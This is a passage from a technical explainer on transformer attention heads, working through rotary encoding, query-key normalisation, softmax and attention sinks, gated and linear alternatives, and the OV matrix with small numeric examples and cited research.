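The example head has two dimensions and therefore one plane. Suppose it rotates queries and keys by 30° per position. Token 3 is two positions after token 1, a difference of 60°, so their score falls from 4 to 4 · cos 60° = 2. Token 3's query and token 2's key start 45° apart, and one position adds 30°, so their score falls from 2 to 2.83 · cos 75° = 0.73. Moving all three tokens a hundred positions further into the text would not change these scores.

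A head with rotary encoding has one QK matrix for each distance Δ = t − p:

`W_QK(Δ) = W_Q R(Δ) W_K^T`

R(Δ) is the matrix that rotates each plane by its own angle. In standard rotary encoding, the rotation affects only where the head attends. *RoVE* (2026) notes that the information a head moves from a token is therefore the same at every distance, and proposes rotating the values as well.

One way researchers handle the family of matrices is to split each matrix into two parts. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, writes W_QK(Δ) as the matrix at distance zero plus a positional part, W_Q (R(Δ) − I) W_K^T, where I is the identity matrix. Bento sums the squared entries of the positional part, divides by the same sum for the distance-zero matrix, and averages over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The result, ρ, measures how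 strongly distance could affect a head's scores, and computing it doesn't require running the model. A head can have a low ρ if its weights lie mostly in the slow planes, where even a long distance rotates the vectors very little.

In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads had low ρ. The rank correlation between ρ and a standard induction measure ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads fell within the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in one model and within the lowest 30% in another. This agrees with the two-head mechanism in the previous section, where the induction head matches content and the earlier previous-token head handles position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found the complementary pattern in Gemma 7B, where heads that relied on the fastest planes attended purely by position, for instance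 always to the previous token. Bento stresses that ρ measures a head's capacity to use position, so a head with a high ρ may still ignore distance on a given text. Many heads with a low ρ are also not induction heads.

The other way is to move the rotation into the token vectors, by first transforming each vector according to its position and then applying one fixed QK matrix per head. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that this is possible under mild assumptions about rank, and that a similar step absorbs biases.

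Rotary encoding also removes much of the freedom to change coordinates without changing the scores. Bento derives that only one rotation and one rescaling per plane remain. The earlier rescaling by 10 and 0.1 treats the two coordinates of a plane differently, so it now changes the scores. With a rotation of 30° per position, it would raise token 3's score with token 1 from 2 to about 175. Multiplying the whole query by 10 and the whole key by 0.1 still leaves the scores unchanged, so Kim's warning about gradients also applies to models with rotary encoding.

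### Normalising queries and keys

A dot product combines direction and length:

`S(t,p) = |q_t| |k_p| cos θ`

Here θ is the angle between the query and the key. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer query multiplies its token's whole row of scores by one factor, which makes that token's attention more concentrated, and that a longer key multiplies a column of scores, which changes how strongly one source token's scores count for every query.

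The lengths can grow during training until the scores are so large that training becomes unstable. Query-key normalisation prevents this by rescaling every query and key before the dot product. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced it for machine translation and multiplied the normalised score by one learned number. Recent open models such as OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 normalise too. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) sets out the usual modern form, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

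`q̂ = γ_q · q / √( mean(q²) + ε )`

The keys have their own gain γ_k, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gains are 1, token 3's query (2, 2) becomes (1, 1), token 1's key stays (1, 1), and token 2's key (1, 0) becomes (1.41, 0). After division by √2, token 3's scores are 1.41, 1 and 0, compared with 2.83, 1.41 and 0 before. Token 1 scored twice as high as token 2 partly because its key was longer, and normalization removes that part of its lead. Without gains, no scaled score can exceed √d in absolute value.

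*nGPT* (2024), a transformer design that normalises nearly everything, points out that if the head normalises its vectors to length 1, their dot product has an expected variance of 1/d. To bring the variance to 1, we would have to multiply by √d, whereas the original transformer divides by √d.

With normalisation, the score is also no longer exactly bilinear. It equals z_t W_QK z_p^T times a factor for the query and a factor for the key (with learned gains, the QK matrix also includes a diagonal matrix between W_Q and W_K^T). Only the key's factor can reorder the source tokens, because the query's factor is the same across a row. We can therefore no longer tell from the QK matrix alone which source token scores highest.

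Tao and colleagues tested whether models use the length of a key. In models with 190 million parameters, they gave each key the length of a key at the same position in a different text, while keeping its direction. The loss rose by 0.188 in a standard model but by only 0.00012 in a model with query-key normalisation, so a model relies on key lengths when they are available. It doesn't necessarily need them, because models trained with normalisation did better than standard ones at 190 million parameters (a validation loss of 4.10 against 4.19) and about equally well at 7 billion (2.90 against 2.89). Tao and colleagues' own design, which encodes length in a pattern of bounded sines and cosines, reached losses of 3.98 and 2.86 at the two sizes.

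### Reading the QK matrix as a table of tokens

In a real model, the rows and columns of W_QK don't correspond to recognisable features, so the raw matrix is hard to read. For a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues solve this by multiplying it by the embedding matrix W_E, which has one row per vocabulary token. In row notation, the result is

`W_E W_QK W_E^T`

This is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the score the head gives that pair of tokens, ignoring position. If the example's three tokens were the whole vocabulary, this would be the score table at the start of this section. With about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search it for the largest scores.

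Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models mainly copied earlier tokens. In the tables, a source token had high scores with the query tokens it could plausibly follow, so heads tended to copy a token where it could come next. Some heads helped complete repeated names. The tokeniser treats " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and raises the probability of "alph". Other heads in these models depended mainly on position, and one always attended to the current token or the one before it.

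Softmax compares scores only within a row, so entries in different rows of the tables are not comparable, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise them. The tables also include only what the embeddings contribute, so from the second layer on they miss the terms that K- and Q-composition add to the score.

A single behaviour may also be spread across the matrices of several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model into small pieces that they could study separately, and found that the pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads. One query-side piece was active on some forms of "to be", and together with a key-side piece it detected "it" followed by one of those forms.

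### High affinity does not mean resemblance

Affinity depends on W_QK, so a head can attend to tokens unlike the one it is updating. If W_QK were the identity matrix, the score would be the plain dot product of z_t and z_p, and the head would attend to similar tokens. In the example, token 3 shares no feature with token 1, one with token 2 and both with itself, so its plain dot products are 0, 1 and 2. Its actual scores with W_QK are 4, 2 and 0, the reverse order.

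A head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 does something similar with countries and cities. Luger, Kamath and colleagues describe it in *HeadVis* (Anthropic, May 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads. The tokens with the most attention were mostly places, along with some people and teams, but it was hard to tell from examples what linked them. In one text, the head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues then wrote test sentences, in which the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did.

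Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They call this same-set suppression.

To find the cause, they collected the head's query for each country and its key for each city, using short neutral sentences, and subtracted the average country query and the average city key. They then compared directions:

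| Vectors compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Country's query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions. The head's query and key matrices turn that similarity into a negative score. The foreign city ends up highest because its score stays near zero while the other four cities' scores go down. Similarly, the example head's W_QK entry for feature 3 on both the query and key sides is −1, so a token with feature 3 scores lower with other tokens that have it.

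These cosines depend partly on the coordinates of the query and key space, as the rescaling example showed, so the figure of −0.47 has no absolute meaning. The individual dot products stay negative under any change of coordinates that preserves the scores. Subtracting the averages removes what all the countries' queries share and what all the cities' keys share. The remaining geometry explains why the foreign city scores higher than the domestic ones, but not why a country attends to cities more than to ordinary words, whose scores might also be near zero.

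In a natural text about a trip to Zambia, the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when updating the token "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The word "a" has no connection to Africa by itself, but an earlier head had attended from it to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia-related features at the position of "a", a case of K-composition. The weight on "a" dropped to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital.

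Part of that drop arises because Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case, not because of Zambia. For the other 51 African countries the researchers tried, the median weight was 0.27, already far below 0.87, so a fairer measure of the suppression is the gap between 0.27 and 0.08. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. Many of its strongest examples don't fit the pattern. Some involve no places, and others have several places from one region with no odd one out.

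The filter heads that Lee and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1-8B do the opposite. Their queries for a category align with the keys of items in that category. Both kinds of head compute the same bilinear form, and only the learned matrices determine whether two related tokens get a high or low score.

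## Softmax: turning scores into weights that sum to one

A head turns its scores into attention weights with one line of code:

`A = softmax(S / sqrt(d) + M, dim=-1)`

M is the causal mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. The setting `dim=-1` makes softmax run along the last index, p. If s_p is the scaled and masked score of source token p for one query token, the weight on p is

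`A_p = exp(s_p) / Σ_j exp(s_j)`

Softmax exponentiates each score, sums the results over the row and divides each one by that sum. For token 3 in the example:

| Step | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| Divide by √2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 | |
| Exponentiate | 16.92 | 4.11 | 1 | 22.03 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.045 | 1 |

The whole attention pattern is:

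| Query token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.045 |

Only a masked token gets a weight of exactly 0, because the exponential of a finite score is always positive. A score of 0 doesn't exclude a token, since e^0 = 1. Without the mask, token 1 would give each of the three tokens a weight of 1/3, and token 2 would give them weights of 0.401, 0.401 and 0.198.

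Masking has to happen before softmax. If a program computed those unmasked weights and then set the last one to 0, token 2 would still have a weight of 0.401 on each of the first two tokens, and that number depends on token 3's key. The model is trained to predict the next token at every position at once, so it could learn to use this leaked information.

### Why softmax is not a contraction

Bourgeois, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EinDecomp*, write softmax in index notation as four steps:

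1. C(t) = max_p s(t,p)
2. E(t,p) = exp( s(t,p) − C(t) )
3. N(t) = Σ_p E(t,p)
4. A(t,p) = E(t,p) / N(t)

Subtracting the row's largest score from each score doesn't change the weights, but it keeps the exponentials small enough to store. The exponential of 100, for example, is too large for the usual 32-bit format.

A contraction only multiplies and adds, so it can express step 3, which is a sum, and step 4, which is a multiplication once we have the reciprocal of N. No einsum string can express the maximum, the exponential or the reciprocal, because they are neither sums nor products of the inputs.

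This fixes the order of the calculation. Suppose the head used its raw scores as weights. Token 3 would then get 4·(0.5, 0) + 2·(0, 4) + 0·(0, 1) = (2, 8). We could reach the same result without computing any scores, by contracting the keys with the values first:

`T = einsum('pd,pm->dm', k, v)`

In the example, T has the rows (0.5, 4) and (0.5, 0), and multiplying token 3's query (2, 2) by T gives (2, 8) again. T stays a 2 × 2 matrix however long the text is, because the head can add each new token's contribution to the existing entries. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) uses this reordering to show that a transformer without softmax computes the same function as a network with a fixed-size memory. For a GPT-2 head, that memory would hold 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The ordinary cache stores 128 numbers per token for each head, so it outgrows the fixed memory after 32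 tokens.

The shortcut fails when softmax is applied between the scores and the values. Each weight then depends on the sum over its whole row, so the head needs every score before it can combine the values. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the mask allows about 50 million pairs, and each head scores all of them.

We could replace the exponential with its series, 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, in which every term is a product of scores. The series has infinitely many terms, so *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025) describes softmax as a polynomial of infinite degree. Keeping only the first few terms gives an approximation that contractions can express.

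### Which changes to the scores leave the weights alone

Dividing one weight by another cancels the sum, so

`A(t,p) / A(t,p′) = exp( (S(t,p) − S(t,p′)) / √d )`

The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Token 3's scores with tokens 1 and 2 differ by 2, which makes one weight e^1.41 = 4.11 times the other. Its scores with tokens 2 and 3 also differ by 2, so the ratio is again 4.11. Other tokens in the row can lower both weights in a pair, but they can't change the ratio.

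Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the weights. For example, if we add (1, 1) to every key, token 3's scores go from 4, 2, 0 to 8, 6, 4, because its query (2, 2) has a dot product of 4 with (1, 1). Token 2's two available scores go from 1 and 1 to 2 and 2. In a model with rotary encoding, adding the same vector to every key still leaves the weights unchanged if we add it after the rotation.

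Adding (1, 1) to token 3's query, by contrast, raises its scores by different amounts, to 6, 3 and 0, and the weights become 0.882, 0.106 and 0.013. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the weights, because it scales the differences between them.

This freedom to shift a whole row is the reason that scores from different rows are not comparable. The example shows how misleading the comparison can be:

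| Pair | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 with itself | 0 | 1 |
| Token 2 with token 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token 3 with token 2 | 2 | 0.187 |

Here the weight falls as the score rises, because each weight also depends on the other scores in its row. Ranking a head's matches across a text by score would therefore give the reverse of ranking them by weight.

### Masking a token and zeroing its weight

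Masking token 2 before softmax and zeroing its weight afterward both stop token 3 from using it, but they give different results. Masking sets token 2's score to minus infinity, so softmax divides all the weight between tokens 1 and 3, which go from 0.768 and 0.045 to 0.944 and 0.056. Zeroing the weight after softmax leaves the other two weights unchanged, so the row sums to 0.813 instead of 1.

Masking scales up every remaining weight by the same factor, here 1/0.813, so it removes token 2's value and also increases the contributions of the other tokens. Zeroing removes only the value, but it produces a row of weights that softmax could never output, so later layers may receive a vector unlike any in training. If the removed token had a small weight, the two methods give nearly the same result. If it had a weight of 0.8, masking would make the other weights five times as large.

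### The derivative and saturation

The quotient rule gives the effect of a small change in score k on weight j. Raising s_k increases exp(s_k) and also the sum underneath every weight in the row:

`∂A_j / ∂s_k = A_j (δ_jk − A_k)`

The symbol δ_jk is 1 if j and k are the same token and 0 otherwise. For token 3, the derivatives are:

| Effect on the weight of | Raising s_1 | Raising s_2 | Raising s_3 |
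|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.178 | −0.143 | −0.035 |
| Token 2 | −0.143 | 0.152 | −0.008 |
| Token 3 | −0.035 | −0.008 | 0.043 |

Each column sums to zero apart from rounding, because the other tokens lose whatever weight one token gains. These figures are for changes in the scaled scores. For changes in the raw scores, we divide them by √d.

The derivative of a weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which peaks at 0.25 when A is one half and shrinks to zero as A approaches 0 or 1, an effect called saturation. When we doubled the example's input earlier, token 3's weight on token 1 rose to 0.997, and its derivative fell from 0.178 to 0.0035, a fiftieth of its original value. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d to keep softmax out of this flat region at the start of training.

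Saturation also affects what a head can learn. Let g be the gradient of the model's error with respect to the head's result for one query token. In Boué's derivation, the signal that reaches the scaled score of source p is

`A_p ( g·v_p − Σ_j A_j g·v_j )`

The bracket compares source p's value with the average value the head currently returns. If p's value would reduce the error more than that average does, training raises p's score. But A_p multiplies the bracket, so a token with a weight near zero gets almost no signal, however useful its value would be.

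### A head with nothing to fetch

Softmax gives a head no direct way to take nothing from the text. Suppose a fourth token follows the three in the example and has only feature 1. Its query is (0, 0) and all its scores are 0, so it puts a weight of 0.25 on each token and takes in the average of their values. To write almost nothing, a head needs a source token whose value is close to zero and whose score is far above the rest. Researchers call a token that collects weight this way an attention sink.

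A sink needs a larger score gap to keep the same weight in a longer text. If the sink's scaled score is 5 and three other tokens score 0, it gets e^5 / (e^5 + 3) = 0.98 of the weight. Against 10,000 tokens with a score of 0, the same gap gives it 0.015, and it would need a gap of 13.1 to reach 0.98.

Several groups noticed the pattern in 2019. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) recall that some called it "null attention" and others found a "no-op" in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. Xiao and colleagues coined the name "attention sink" in 2023, in work on generating very long texts with a limited cache. They found that dropping the oldest keys and values made the model's output collapse, and that permanently keeping the first few tokens restored stable generation. The collapse is severe because evicting a sink has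 the same effect as masking it: softmax spreads the sink's weight, 0.8 or more, over ordinary tokens with ordinary values.

Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in the open Llama 3.1 models whose average weight on the first token was above 0.8. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion, so most heads in the largest model do little on a typical prompt. The first token in these prompts is usually a special marker, here called the start token, that the tokeniser puts before the text.

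Ran-Milo proved that some tasks make a sink unavoidable. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, defines a task in which a head must return the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a trigger token and must return zero at every other position. The start token has no content, and the other tokens have random content. Any single-layer softmax model that solves this task nearly perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the start token at every position without a trigger. The argument goes by contradiction:

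1. Suppose the head puts a noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position where the answer is zero.
2. Its output there can be zero only if the value matrix shrinks those tokens' content to almost nothing.
3. At the trigger position the head needs that same content to compute the average, and it has gone.

The proof uses only two properties of softmax: the weights have a fixed minimum sum, and adding a token never raises the weight of another. Ran-Milo's result is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must have a sink at some position but not every head needs one. This was consistent with a trained model with four layers of four heads, in which one head put almost no weight on the start token and others had clear sinks. When Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, the models solved the task without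 any sink.

The task is artificial, but real heads behave similarly. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the start token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest.

### Do sinks protect the model from mixing too much?

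Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks serve a broader purpose by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers or over a long text the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts most of its weight on a sink barely changes the vectors.

They give three pieces of evidence for this. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start token. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks hardly formed at 128 tokens and became common in models trained on longer texts, while all the models reached similar losses. The third piece of evidence is the rise from 46% to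 78% across the Llama models.

The context-length experiment is the most convincing of the three because the researchers controlled everything else. The Llama models differ in depth, width and number of heads all at once. The Gemma test has a different weakness: Gemma may depend on its start token, in which case some of the extra spread would come from a model that no longer works properly. When the group trained small models with the start token always in first place, removing it at test time abolished the sinks but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

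A sink can scale down a head's output as well as switch it off, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. If the sink's value is close to zero and its weight is w, the head returns 1 − w times the average it would have taken from the other tokens. They trained models of 2 billion parameters and capped the extreme activations in the residual stream that accompany sinks. With a cap of 100, training failed, and with a cap of 1,000, the final loss rose from 1.964 to 1.970. When they gave the model another way to rescale each head's output, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, with a loss of 1.960 compared with 1.957 uncapped. This suggests that the extreme activations serve a useful function that another mechanism can perform instead.

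Researchers do not all agree that the sink is always empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that in such models the sink token encodes global information that shapes the output. A large weight on the first token therefore strongly suggests that a head is idle, but confirming this requires checking the token's value vector.

### How the first token becomes the sink

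Under a causal mask, the first token's weight on itself is always 1. Every other token receives an average of several values, and averages vary less than single values. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) tests whether this difference makes the first token an attention sink. When researchers blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones, it became a sink too. Amplifying the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but lengthening its vector did not. The paper also shows that Llama 3.1-8B forms a sink at the first position within two layers even without a start token, so a start token is not essential.

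In Llama-2-7B, the average weight on the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the length of that token's residual-stream vector jumps at the same layer. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLP layers produce the extreme values. Layer normalisation then turns the vector into nearly the same sparse vector on every prompt, so its key hardly varies and heads that need a sink can produce queries that match it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are shorter than those of other tokens, and that its high scores come instead from the small angle between its key and the queries.

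However, the first token can receive a large share of the attention without extreme activations. In one experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team, changing the value vectors cut the largest activations from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention.

### Gating a head's output

That experiment comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, who compared more than 30 ways of adding a gate to attention. Their best version multiplies each head's result by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the query token:

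`r = r * sigmoid(einsum('te,ed->td', Z, W_G))`

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. W_G is a new weight matrix for each head. The attention weights still sum to one, but a gate near 0 lets the head output almost nothing, whatever those weights are. The group trained a mixture-of-experts model on 400 billion tokens. The model has 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token. The table gives the average weight on the first token and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

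| Gate | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One number per head and dimension | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same numbers for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values, before the weighted sum | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Independent of the input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to the range 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate can remove the sink only if it can close separately for each head and each query token. Models with the restricted gate, which can never fall below one half, kept their sinks. This is what we would expect if sinks form when a head has nothing to fetch.

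The gain in accuracy also has other sources. The gate shared by all heads achieves most of the improvement in perplexity while leaving 30% of the weight on the first token. Normalising each head's output, without a gate, also reduced perplexity to 5.847. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity that the gate puts between W_V and W_O, which would otherwise combine into a single matrix. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because adding query heads with as many parameters as the best gate only reduced perplexity to 5.953. The gate adds less than 2% to the running time.

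The gate helped most on long texts. The group trained smaller models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the models' rotary encoding to cover 128,000. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens before the extension (79.5 without the gate, 79.8 with it). After the extension, the ungated model scored 31.7 at 128,000 tokens and the gated one scored 58.8. The group suggests, but does not prove, that a sink depends on a finely tuned gap between scores, which the altered rotation disrupts.

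Released models have taken different routes. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues compared four of them:

- Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 use ordinary softmax attention and have strong sinks on the first token.
- Qwen3-Next uses gated attention and has much weaker ones.
- OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each head a learned sink, so the unused weight goes to a parameter instead of a real token.

The learned sink leaves softmax unchanged but receives some of the weight, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. The larger the sink's share, the more the head is switched off.

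### Sigmoid weights

Another option is to drop the shared sum and apply a sigmoid to each score separately. Token 3's scaled scores of 2.83, 1.41 and 0 would give weights of 0.944, 0.804 and 0.5, which sum to 2.25. Unlike with softmax, masking token 2 leaves the other weights unchanged, adding (1, 1) to every key changes the weights, and a given score produces the same weight in every row.

With sigmoid in place of softmax, a head can ignore every token by giving each one a very negative score, and researchers have found that sinks disappear. But an untrained head's scores are near 0, which sigmoid turns into weights of about one half, so a head reading 10,000 tokens would start with weights that sum to about 5,000. Qiu and colleagues link the instability of sigmoid attention to these large initial outputs. Softmax prevents them because its weights always sum to one.

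### Attention without softmax

The simplest option is to use the scores directly, without a nonlinear function, which makes the whole layer a polynomial in its input. Models in this family, known as linear attention, have the fixed-size memory described earlier, and most add further changes to make training work.

Evidence on how well linear attention performs compared with softmax is mixed. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) compared them on a small logical task. Softmax heads learned it within a few passes over the data in almost all runs, while linear attention eventually succeeded in only about half. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) concluded that no linear method matched softmax on downstream tasks. But in the 2-billion-parameter comparison by Qiu and colleagues, linear attention reached a lower loss than softmax (1.933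 compared with 1.964), and a hybrid with one softmax layer for every three linear ones reached 1.926. Average loss mostly reflects ordinary next-token prediction, so it is a poor measure of how well a model looks up one particular token in a long text, which is hard to do from a fixed-size memory. Hybrids keep some softmax layers for that purpose.

Bilinear attention is closer to the original design. It gives each head two sets of queries and keys, computes two tables of scores and multiplies them entry by entry. With B as a mask of ones and zeros, one einsum line computes the whole step from scores to result:

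`r = einsum('td,pd,tc,pc,tp,pm->tm', q1, k1, q2, k2, B, v)`

Four factors come from queries and keys and one from the values, so the result is a polynomial of degree 5 in Z. If both sets are the same, each weight is the square of a score, and token 3's weights in the example would be 16, 4 and 0.

Logan Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, measured the cost of this change by training four models of about 500 million parameters until they reached the same loss. The model with bilinear attention and a similarly simplified MLP layer needed about 4% more batches of data. Riggs lists several reasons for caution:

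- The bilinear models had about 10% more parameters, because of the second set of queries and keys.
- Softmax ran faster on the hardware thanks to specialised code, and the comparison assumes equal speed per step.
- In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that the training settings were tuned for softmax at that size.

Riggs's own estimate is that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

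Bilinear attention also allows the reordering that softmax prevents, using a running total of d² × d numbers for a head of width d. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text and the cube of the head's width, while the work for softmax grows with the square of the length and in proportion to the width. At these rates, the reordered version does less arithmetic once the text has more than d² tokens, or 16,384 for a head of width 128. Riggs gives a much lower threshold of 1,600. However, the rank of a bilinear attention pattern can't exceed d², whereas softmax can produce a pattern of full rank at any length.

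Removing softmax also makes the attention weights harder to interpret. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out that, without softmax, nothing forces the weights to be positive or to sum to one. A row of the attention pattern then no longer divides one unit of attention among the tokens.

In return, researchers can analyse the layer from its weights alone. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) write a bilinear layer as a single tensor of weights contracted with several copies of the input. They then compare two networks by comparing their tensors, without running either on any data. In one test, which used bilinear layers without attention, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a "9". The network behaved normally on clean images, so measures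 based on those images missed the change, but the tensor comparison detected it and located it in the output for "9". The group also used this method to follow the training of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. No one has yet done so for a model the size of those in everyday use.

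## The weighted sum of values: what reaches each token

In its last contraction over tokens, the head multiplies each source token's value by its attention weight and adds up the products:

`r = einsum('tp,pd->td', A, v)`

For token 3 in the example, this gives

`r_3 = 0.768·(0.5, 0) + 0.187·(0, 4) + 0.045·(0, 1) = (0.384, 0.792)`

The output matrix W_O then carries the result back to the residual stream. Its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the head writes (0.384, 0, 0.792). The model adds this to token 3's own vector, (0, 1, 1), and gets (0.384, 1, 1.792). Token 3 had no feature 1 before this step, and it now has some from token 1. The same calculation for all three tokens gives:

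| Token | Result r | Written to the residual stream | Vector afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.25, 2) | (0.25, 0, 2) | (0.25, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (0.384, 0.792) | (0.384, 0, 0.792) | (0.384, 1, 1.792) |

Barbiero calls this step a convex combination, which means a weighted sum whose weights are never negative and add up to one. If the three values are plotted as points in the plane, token 3's result lies inside the triangle they form. It can't be longer than the longest value, and none of its entries can exceed the largest corresponding entry among the values. Using the raw scores as weights gave (2, 8), far outside the triangle. Values that point in opposite directions cancel, so a head that splits its weight evenly between (0, 4) and (0, −4) outputs (0, 0). These limits apply only to the result r. The residual stream can keep growing because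 every head adds to it.

This sum is the only step in a transformer that moves information from one token's vector to another's. Readers can check this in Barbiero's listing for Steerling-8B, where only two of the 15 einsum lines contain both t and p. One scores the pairs and the other sums the values, and the scores affect token t's vector only through the weights in that sum. All the other lines, including the MLP's, work on each token separately. Taylor finds the same thing in the diagrams, where the attention pattern is the only tensor that acts on the position index.

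A token can still affect the result through the weights, even when it contributes little of its own value. When we masked token 2 in the previous section, token 1's weight rose from 0.768 to 0.944. This would raise the first entry of token 3's result from 0.384 to 0.472, even though token 2's value has a zero in that entry.

A layer's heads all do this at once, and their outputs add. If we give every weight matrix an extra index n for the head, the last line of the layer becomes

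`h = einsum('ntd,nde->te', r, W_O)`

The output subscript omits n, so einsum sums over the heads. All heads in a layer take the same Z as input, so one head's output can affect other heads only in later layers.

### The OV matrix

The values, the weighted sum and the output projection are all linear once we have the weights, so we can merge them. In index notation, with f for the residual-stream dimension the head writes to, the three steps are:

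1. v(p,d) = Σ_e Z(p,e) W_V(e,d)
2. r(t,d) = Σ_p A(t,p) v(p,d)
3. h(t,f) = Σ_d r(t,d) W_O(d,f)

Substituting the first two into the third, and doing the sum over d first, gives

`h(t,f) = Σ_p Σ_e A(t,p) W_OV(e,f) Z(p,e)`

Here W_OV = W_V W_O is the head's OV matrix. Like the QK matrix, it has a row and a column for each dimension of the residual stream, and its rank is at most the width of the head. In the example it is:

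| Feature of the source token | Written to feature 1 | Written to feature 2 | Written to feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The head copies feature 1 at half strength, turns feature 2 into feature 3, and writes the negative of feature 3 when it reads feature 3. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so a model can remove something from it only by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads specialise in this. These heads attend mainly to the current token and write the negative of what they read.

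In the formula, the number that multiplies Z(p,e) is the product A(t,p) · W_OV(e,f). Elhage and colleagues write the array of all these products as A ⊗ W_OV (in their column notation, A ⊗ W_O W_V). The symbol ⊗ stands for a tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one array by every entry of the other and sums over nothing. So A mixes tokens without touching the features inside their vectors, and W_OV transforms each vector without looking at any other token. Only four products in token 3's output are not zero:

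| Source token | Feature read | Feature written | Weight × OV entry | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.768 × 0.5 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.187 × 4 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.045 × 4 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.045 × (−3) | −0.136 |

The last three add up to 0.792, apart from rounding.

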